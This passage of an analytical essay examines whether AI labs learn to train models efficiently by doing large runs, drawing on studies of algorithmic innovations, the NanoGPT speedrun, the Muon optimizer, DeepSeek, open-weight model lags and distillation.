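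Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer uses, is a better example of a benefit that is hard to notice in small runs. Its inventor introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, where it didn't look important. It became very useful once models grew. But it barely changes the compute needed for training, and its inventor found it before anyone much needed it.

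*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that some methods might even hurt performance in small training runs but improve it in large ones. A lab that tests ideas only at small scale would discard them. There may be many such methods, and we wouldn't necessarily know, because researchers rarely publish ideas that failed their first test.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects to Josephson's argument on the grounds that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that progress hasn't slowed even though developers now do fewer runs near the frontier. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading lab may use dozens or hundreds of H100 processors for a test, which is far more than an academic can usually get and probably enough to identify a promising method.

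That reply weakens the case for an early large training run. A hundred H100s running for a month at 40% of their capacity perform about 10^23 operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the largest pre-training run that Mohri and colleagues mention. If experiments of that size are enough, a lab needs a large budget for experiments but can postpone its $1 billion run. A rich lab still has an advantage over a poor one because it owns more chips, not because it has trained bigger models.

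Forethought also argues that researchers need less skill to recognise scale-dependent gains as compute grows, because the gains become so large that even a clumsy test reveals them. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, a badly built one might have been only 100 times more efficient than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but everyone would still have noticed. A lab that starts late with a lot of compute might therefore recognise such methods quite easily.

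### Keeping a very large run going

Practice at full scale probably matters most for engineering. If a processor fails once every five years on average, a machine with eight of them would run for about seven months between failures, but a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 26 minutes. If each failure wasted ten minutes, the cluster would lose more than a third of its time. Cutting the delay to one minute per failure would reduce the loss to about 4%. Engineers can practise recovering from failures on a small cluster, but some faults appear only when a very large number of processors work together, as OpenAI's engineers found with GPT-4.5.

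Training can also become unstable, so that the model suddenly gets worse and engineers have to go back to an earlier point or start again. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that several innovations made training much more stable but saved little compute. One of them, a simpler way of normalising the numbers inside the network, saved only 9% in the small ablations. Savings measured in small runs can badly understate the value of such a method to a lab doing a large run. If the method raised the chance that a $1 billion run succeeds from 80% to 95%, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the expected cost of a finished model would fall from $1.25 billion to $1.05 billion.

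These savings are the closest thing in AI to what chip firms learned by making a new process work in the factory, but they are limited. A lab with 40% utilisation, meaning that 40% of its chips' theoretical capacity goes into useful calculation, can gain at most another 2.5x by raising it. Algorithmic efficiency is supposed to improve by about that much every year.

Most of this engineering also does not change the number of operations. Practice at scale may well explain why one lab's runs finish sooner and cost less than another's, without explaining why the whole field needs less compute each year.

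### Did labs find what they were looking for?

Even if past gains depended on scale, future gains may not have to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which capability K depends on the quality of algorithms A and training compute T like this:

K = min(A, T) · T

If A and T are both 10, K is 100. Doubling A to 20 leaves K at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T as well raises K to 400. In such a world, research would soon stop raising K if labs stopped scaling compute.

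The paper goes too far in saying that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows conclusively that past progress favoured large scales, because that finding relies on an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. The paper also suggests that labs developed methods that work best at large scales because they expected to have more compute. If so, this is an example of what economists call directed technical change, in which researchers look for the kind of improvement that will be most profitable.

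Suppose a lab can develop only one of two methods. The first makes every run twice as efficient, while the second does nothing at today's scale but gives a tenfold gain in runs 100 times larger. A lab that expects to train those larger models soon will choose the second, and a historian will later find that progress depended on scale. If the lab had expected its budget to stay the same, it would have chosen the first, and it would have had no way to check that the second worked.

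This explanation fits the Transformer only partly. Its inventors introduced it before the sharp rise in language-model compute in 2018 and 2019, so they can't have been responding to that rise. But the labs that later refined the Transformer and neglected the alternatives knew they would soon be training much larger models. We can only observe a history in which compute kept growing, so nobody knows how many good methods for small runs researchers would have found if they had looked harder.

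The argument applies better to a permanent limit on compute than to a short wait. A lab that postpones a $1 billion run until next year still wants methods that will work at that size, so it has no reason to turn to methods for small models in the meantime. It needs experiments large enough to show which gains will grow with scale, and it can pay for those without paying for the full run.

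## What has been learned with little compute?

Researchers discovered many of the methods behind today's large models in far smaller experiments. If labs can usually learn this way, they don't need to train at large scale to find out how to train efficiently, which removes one of the main arguments for the learning-by-doing defence.

### The cost of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. For each, Barnett found the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for every model trained in the experiments, including ablations. The original Transformer experiments totaled 4 × 10^19 FLOP and all ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 processors.

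Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers didn't need to train a model to check that it would be just as good. Some needed a lot of chips for a short time. Work on PTD-P, a way of dividing a model among processors, used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A lab can't learn this on one machine, but it needs the cluster for only a few training steps.

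The innovation that used the most compute, training a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. Barnett's estimates for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Dion* (2025), so training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The top innovation therefore used about 1% as much compute as that run, and all 36 together used about 4%.

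These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helped in larger models. But even if the true total were ten times higher, it would be less than half the compute used in Llama 3's final training run. A more serious gap is that Barnett could study only published methods, because closed labs may have found others that took far more compute. The catalogue also doesn't cover post-training.

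Innovations are also taking more compute to develop. Among the methods that used a meaningful amount of compute, the total rose 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and the capacity of the hardware rose 2.1x. Barnett describes this as a yearly doubling. If it continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. However, the compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so these experiments are becoming smaller relative to those runs.

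Researchers may also use more compute simply because they have it. The catalogue lists DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments at about 10^23 FLOP, but Porian and colleagues later found nearly the same rule with about 1/300 as much compute.

Barnett examined whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. Capping each project at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations studied. The true share might be higher, because researchers working under such a cap would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute, or lower, because the estimate leaves out failed experiments.

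Innovations differ in value, which a simple count ignores. The limit would have allowed the Transformer, the most valuable method on the list, because it took far less compute than GPT-2. The limit would have blocked the Chinchilla experiments and DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design, at least as researchers carried them out.

### A race on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight H100s and reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. They start from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and may change the model's design, the optimizer and the code.

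Training took 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time 31-fold, to 86 seconds, according to METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments, one of them writes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). The contest measures time, and part of the gain came from making the chips work faster rather than from needing fewer operations.

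Most of the ideas in the speedrun came from existing work. METR traced the source of each record and found that methods taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7x faster, while adaptations of existing methods contributed 3.0x and ideas invented in the speedrun contributed 1.6x. Inventions became more common once contestants had caught up with published research, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones.

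In July 2026, METR estimated how much work these improvements took. Two of the most prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model that examined the code for every record estimated 10 hours for each 1%. It had underestimated the hours the two contributors spent on their own records, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. The cost of each 1% stayed about the same as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half.

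At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 1,100 hours of work and cost less than $170,000. Doubling efficiency would be worth $500 million to a lab planning a $1 billion run, so the work would be justified even if only a small part of the gain carried over to large models.

The estimate is shaky because it depends on two people's memories and a model's guesses. It leaves out the work of the researchers whose papers gave contestants ideas, and the roughly 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking about the contest and discussing it with others. METR warns that tricks suited only to small models probably won't help at the frontier.

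Compute was a minor expense. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records. They said contestants often worked on a single H100 until the final tests, and one of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

By contrast, when METR had AI agents try to beat the record, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. The two best agents improved the time by only about 1% and 1.5% after METR had spent up to $10,000 on each. METR partly blames its own set-up, which kept 32 chips available to each agent at all times. If agents start to produce ideas faster than labs can test them, labs will need far more chips for small experiments than the human contestants did.

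### Making Muon work in a large model

METR classed only one of the 77 records as a breakthrough: the third, which introduced an optimizer called Muon. An optimizer is the rule for updating a model's parameters at each training step. The usual one, AdamW, sets the step size for each parameter separately, while Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters together. Muon takes a running average of recent gradients, which tends to push the matrix mainly in a few directions, and evens it out so that the weaker directions count as much as the strong ones.

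*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported that the Muon optimizer got over 30% more out of the training data while adding less than 3% to the training time. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Eight H100s can perform at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in 45 minutes, so K2's training run was over 100,000 times larger than any successful run in the NanoGPT speedrun.

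Moonshot got there in stages. It first trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. As *MuonAll* (2025) explains, the company made two changes to Muon. It added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and it adjusted the size of the updates. *AdaMuon* (2025) gives the resulting rule:

W_new = W − η · (γ·O + λ·W), where γ = 0.2 · √max(m, n)

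W is an m × n parameter matrix, O is the evened-out update, η is the step size and λ is the weight decay strength. Without weight decay, the parameters could grow too large for the number format used in training to represent precisely. This problem builds up over trillions of tokens, so it is hard to notice in a race that lasts a few minutes.

The other change corrects for the size of the matrix. After Muon evens out an update, a typical entry in O is about 1/√max(m, n) in size. That is about 0.03 for a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and 0.01 for one with 10,000, so parameters in bigger matrices would get smaller updates. Multiplying by γ keeps the updates at about 0.2, close to what AdamW produces, so engineers can use one step size for both optimizers. The correction depends on scale, but anyone can work it out with algebra.

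As Moonshot AI scaled up for K2, it ran into a new problem with attention, the mechanism language models use to decide which earlier parts of a text matter. Attention multiplies sets of numbers called queries and keys to get a score for each part, and training can become unstable if the scores become enormous. The problem arose more often with Muon than with AdamW, and Moonshot AI found the existing remedies inadequate. One remedy caps the scores, but *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) notes that the products behind them have already grown too large by then. Another normalises the queries and keys, but it didn't fit K2, which uses a memory-saving form of attention that never computes the full keys when the model is in use, according to the Chinese-language notes *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025).

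Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each part of the attention mechanism after every update. If the score is above Moonshot's chosen threshold of 100, QK-Clip scales down the parameters that produce the queries and keys. For instance, halving both sets of parameters reduces a score of 400 to 100. K2 then completed training without any sudden rises in the loss.

Muon therefore needed larger experiments than the speedrun, but not necessarily a run as large as K2's. According to the news report *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer*, Moonshot first trained a model with 53 billion parameters using ordinary Muon and checked that QK-Clip didn't harm training. It used QK-Clip at full scale only after that. Moonshot clearly learned something from preparing for the large run, but it seems to have learned most of the lesson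 before the run itself.

Other developers are still adapting Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW in runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, although some parameters in one model did better with AdamW. DeepSeek used Muon to train the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company got better results on a later model by applying Muon separately to each part of the attention mechanism.

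Large clusters also created engineering problems that don't appear on eight chips. With AdamW, each chip can update its share of the parameters independently. Muon needs the gradients for a whole layer, so engineers at NVIDIA built a system that assigns different layers to different chips. In theory, Muon adds only about 0.5% to the computation for a model the size of the largest Llama 3, but *Dion* points out that this figure excludes the work that existing software duplicated across many chips.

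Experiments on tiny models can show whether a change to the Muon optimizer will become more useful with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a version of Muon with a different weight decay schedule. In the smallest models, tuning ordinary Muon equally well removed about 90% of this version's apparent advantage. Without that tuning, the experiment would have overstated the gain about tenfold. The share that remained rose from 10% to 21% as the models grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, which showed that the gain was real and growing.

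A lab that starts now doesn't have to repeat Moonshot's work. PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use, includes an option to adjust the size of Muon's updates the way Moonshot did.

### Old recipes and new data

The speedrun fixes the data and allows changes to everything else. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that varied both the data and the training recipe. They took a publicly known recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

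The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which would take the speedrun's eight chips about 50 minutes at 40% of their capacity. At that size, the newest data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together, they improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.49x to 1.65x.

That yearly rate comes to about 15x over six years, a third of the 44x obtained by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. Patel and Han say the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects on benchmark scores can be additive without the compute savings multiplying, so estimates that multiply separate gains from data and algorithms may be too high.

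The result is close to other estimates for small models. METR cites separate analyses by Whitfill and Gundlach, who both found that the number of operations needed to train a GPT-2-sized model fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 per year.

If efficiency at the frontier improves 3x a year, a rate of 1.57x is about 40% of that progress on a log scale. If labs could make only the gains that show up in runs this small, a $1 billion run would cost about $637 million after a year, instead of the $333 million it would cost at the 3x rate. The lab would still save $363 million by waiting. This estimate is probably too pessimistic about waiting, because labs could do much larger experiments than these without doing a frontier run.

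However, Patel and Han's experiment measures gains in small runs and doesn't show that researchers used small runs to discover them. One data innovation in Barnett's catalogue, feeding a model high-quality text near the end of training, came from an academic-led team but took 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, over 10,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs.

The experiment could also understate what recipes contribute. Patel and Han think the main value of research on models has been to make larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping long runs stable and fitting large models into memory. They say the benefits of some methods, such as normalising the queries and keys, may appear only at larger scale. But the speedrun's contestants adopted that method within their first 20 records, so it may help small models too.

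The gains from data could shrink in larger models, because other filtering experiments have shown that poor text harms them less. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which is larger and more varied than OpenWebText, did much worse, probably because its patents, legal opinions and computer code don't help much with multiple-choice questions in English. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, and they tuned only one main training setting. They think the true uncertainty about recipes is greater than their error bars suggest.

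### DeepSeek's shortage of chips

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that innovated with limited compute. For DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, it developed multi-head latent attention (MLA), the memory-saving form of attention that Moonshot later used in K2. While a language model writes, it stores keys and values for all the earlier text so it doesn't have to recalculate them. MLA compresses them so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

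DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, also saves resources. An older method trains a second model to predict each answer's score, then checks whether the answer did better than predicted. Instead of training a second model, GRPO has the original model write several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below.

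The company has continued in this direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many operations for each new token as its predecessor, and 10% as much memory for keys and values. However, these savings and MLA's mainly reduce the compute and memory needed to run models. They help with reinforcement learning, in which a model has to write many answers, but do much less to reduce the compute needed for pre-training.

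Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that a shortage of compute encourages labs to risk trying unusual methods that could greatly reduce the compute they need. A lab with much larger runs loses more if a new method fails, so it may prefer methods it already trusts. Aircraft plants likewise improved most when they were near capacity. But DeepSeek is only one example of a successful company, and nobody knows what it would have invented with ten times as many chips.

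DeepSeek's experiments weren't especially small either. Barnett's estimate for MLA is 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP, the third-highest in the catalogue. That is about 4% of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek-R1, the company's 2025 reasoning model. DeepSeek had much less compute than OpenAI but far more than a university or a speedrun contestant.

Epoch AI also argues that labs with more compute have produced many of the most important innovations, such as Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which came from Google and OpenAI. This is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of chips is an advantage overall. It is much weaker evidence that the innovations came from large-scale practice, because rich labs can also hire better researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing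 power. And Google's researchers developed the Transformer on a single machine.

Reasoning models are the hardest of these examples to explain without large-scale training. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI assumes that nearly all of this compute went into GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI probably turned into o1. If so, OpenAI started from a model that it had already trained to sell. DeepSeek used less compute, but R1 came a few months later, after o1 had shown that the approach worked.

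## How fast does know-how reach smaller developers?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days after a proprietary model first scored as well, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Lags this short are a problem for the third link in the learning-by-doing defence, which is that a lab must keep enough of what it learns from the practice it pays for.

A follower can match a model's scores without learning how its developer trained it, because the follower may have found its own method or trained on the other model's answers. Capability can therefore spread faster than the know-how for training a model cheaply. Economists estimated that a memory-chip maker learned about a third as much from each chip a rival produced as from each chip it produced itself. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, so we have to rely on how long followers take to catch up, how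 much compute they need, and what we know about how they learn.

### Three months behind, or ten

For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days between the date it became available to download and the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

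Most other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on its capabilities index since January, up from about three months in an October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's data on how long a task models can complete. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a much larger gap on those with private questions. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

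| Comparison with the proprietary or US frontier | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general index, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, general index, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, length of task | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
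| Open-weight models, hacking | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models, general index, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4–14) |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks casts the most doubt on arguments that assume short lags. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark or train it on text that contains the questions, but they can't easily do either with a private one. Followers may therefore catch up on test scores sooner than on general ability, although the difference may also arise because private benchmarks test different skills.

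The estimated lag also depends on the method. Developers release models only every few months, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. Comparing it with the better of the two makes the lag look too short, and comparing it with the worse makes it look too long, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Raschka uses the better one. Small differences in score can also be misleading, because a few percent can represent many months of work. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), for example, describes a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models.

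All these figures count from a model's public release. Frontier labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so followers' lag behind the labs' internal models is probably longer.

The leading labs' lead hasn't grown much on Epoch AI's index. We might expect it to grow if experience gave them an increasing advantage, because they add far more practice each year than anyone else. But followers have also been buying more compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, guessed that the capability gap between American and Chinese labs had stayed about the same because the compute gap had also stayed about the same.

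### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Ho's essay is about labs with roughly a tenth as much compute as frontier labs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

Smaller developers sometimes come close to a frontier model's performance with much less training compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index with about an eighth of the compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, with about an eleventh of the compute.

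Waiting explains only part of this. If efficiency improves 3x to 10x a year, waiting three months would have saved DeepSeek 1.3x to 1.8x, and waiting nearly six would have saved Moonshot 1.7x to 3x. The two companies therefore gained roughly another four- to sevenfold saving from something other than waiting.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence, and Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had little interest in minimizing the compute they used to reach those scores. Still, the saving is large enough to call for an explanation.

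### Papers, weights and people

Followers can quickly use published ideas, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did with Muon, but papers are a worse way to learn routines. Moonshot could explain QK-Clip in a few lines of algebra, whereas a new team can't learn the habits that help engineers find rare faults in a very large run just by reading a paper.

Frontier labs read the same papers as smaller developers. Ho points out that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a discovery. A way of spreading know-how helps followers catch up only if they gain more from it than the leaders do. Open publication by followers may widen the gap, because leaders can use a follower's discovery in much larger runs, where some methods save more compute.

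Downloadable weights give smaller developers a model's finished capability and its design, but not the text that the original developer chose for training or the code that prepared it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include training data and code, such as OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia.

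Closed labs publish less than they used to. According to a Fudan University commentary on Stanford's AI Index, developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 as major companies disclosed less about their data and models. Smaller developers can therefore learn less from frontier labs' papers than they could when Google published the Transformer.

Researchers who change jobs can take along knowledge that papers leave out. Someone who has worked on large runs knows which experiments failed and which warning signs matter. Ho gives the example of staff moving from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But staff also move to labs with more compute, especially from universities, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States. Frontier labs cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area, so gossip and job changes there may help them more than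 they help followers elsewhere.

Nobody has measured how much know-how moves with staff. The nearest figure Ho offers comes from economics. A firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. That is a sizeable benefit, but Ho doubts that even economists who take such spillovers seriously would expect them to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

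### Knowing that it can be done

A successful model shows other labs that an approach works, even if its developer publishes nothing about it. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1.

Suppose there are ten plausible research directions, each costs $100 million to test, and only one works. A lab that tests them in random order will spend $550 million on average before it succeeds. A lab that already knows which direction worked will spend $100 million, or 82% less, even if it knows no details of the method.

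In late 2020, Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but described the design only broadly. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold without knowing AlphaFold 2's exact architecture or training methods. By Ho's estimates, RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute (1.4 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^21). It scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, so the team had closed most of the gap but hadn't reproduced the result.

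Ho has also heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after o1's announcement. Anthropic had plenty of compute, so if the rumour is true, the hint from o1's announcement helped another frontier lab at least as much as it helped followers.

Followers who know what worked still need to run experiments, and they spend most of their compute on them. Ho supposes that a full training run also takes about three months, even for a company that knows exactly what to do. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only 64 days after the frontier model it matched. Unless Moonshot's run was much shorter than three months, the company must have started before it could have seen that model. The short lag fits better with a company that was already practising on its own, and perhaps used the leader's model to improve its own in the last stages of training, than with one copying from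 scratch.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the channel that most clearly favours followers. In the loose sense now common, it means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The original method trained the weaker model on the stronger one's probabilities for every possible next token, which outsiders usually can't see. Training on the answers gives the follower capability without showing it how the leader got its model to produce them.

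The clearest example is DeepSeek's own. It distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, with these results on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and a multiple-choice science test (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
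| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model uses about a fifth as many parameters per token as R1 and keeps 95% of its MATH score. It does much worse on GPQA, where guessing scores 25% and the model keeps only about half of R1's advantage over guessing. The savings from distillation therefore depend heavily on the test. Ho found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH.

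The distillation itself took very little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. One pass through them with the 32B model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. But that excludes the much larger amount of compute Alibaba had already used to train Qwen2.5. A follower needs a decent model to distil into, whether its own or somebody else's.

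To see how much distillation saves across many abilities, Ho looked at two other cases. Olmo 3, from Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Voters who compared answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

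From this patchy evidence, Ho concludes that distillation could reduce the compute followers need several-fold, but probably not tenfold. My rough estimate of four- to sevenfold savings for DeepSeek and Moonshot falls in the same range. Those savings may not have come from distillation, though, because both companies had also developed efficient methods of their own.

Followers may be able to collect a lot of data this way. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and alleges that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

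Ho gives several reasons to expect only limited gains from distillation. Small models can't absorb all of a large model's abilities, and he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, which would fit the longer lags on private tests. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning, so followers still have to build the training tasks and run the training themselves. A frontier lab can also keep its best model private, or sell it only to selected customers. Distillation can help a follower get closer to the leader, but the follower needs something else to overtake it.

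### Is it mostly the data?

Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that distillation works so well because data is the main source of progress. Labs have improved their models largely by buying or generating examples for one skill after another, and companies that supply expert-written examples earn billions of dollars a year. Followers can get much of the benefit of this data by sending requests to a model through its public API, but they can't extract its training settings or small improvements in its design this way. Patel reasons that if those had driven most of the progress, followers would have found it harder to catch up.

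In Patel and Han's experiment, newer data saved much more compute than newer recipes, which gives the argument some support. But the ease of catching up is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would expect short lags whether data mattered most or methods mattered just as much and spread by other routes. Although training methods don't leak through an API, they do spread through papers, staff and open models, as Muon did. Followers can also invent their own.

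If Patel is right, a lab would find it harder to profit from going first. Its expensive examples would be the asset that leaks most easily, and the engineering skill it manages to keep would contribute less than those examples do. Much of the leader's advantage would also have been bought rather than learned from practice.

### What stays with the developer

Followers' success doesn't mean that developers are all equally efficient. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what every developer knows from what only one of them knows. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and fitted this formula to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge:

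ln(y / (1 − y)) = k + β·log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score after correcting for guesses, C is training compute and k is a constant. δ depends on when the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers share. ν is the developer's own effect, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

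Dividing an effect by β (0.79) and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute multiplier. DeepSeek's effect was 0.28, so it got as much from each operation as a typical small developer got from about 2.3. Microsoft's multiplier was about 60. Progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5x increase in compute between the first period and the last, or about 3.5x a year.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than any of this. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. They attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance to compute and 88% of the later one's, and conclude from these figures that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, which is enough to account for the whole improvement on its own.

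That growth figure is doubtful because it implies that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the later Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, compute grew about 630-fold. Under the formula, that growth would still account for 2.2 points of the 2.5-point rise on the left-hand side, so the main conclusion holds. Mertens and colleagues also got similar results after leaving out the models with the least reliable compute figures.

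Efficiency matters much more for models below the frontier. Among the main developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with shared and company-specific improvements contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Part of the decline comes from distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, which set the main developers' record, by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into it. The record excludes the compute used to train the original.

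Mertens and colleagues conclude that some know-how stays inside companies and that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. That supports the third link, but it doesn't show that companies gained the know-how by training large models. If they had, the developers with the largest models should be the most efficient. They found a weak tendency for developers with larger models to be less efficient, but the result is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

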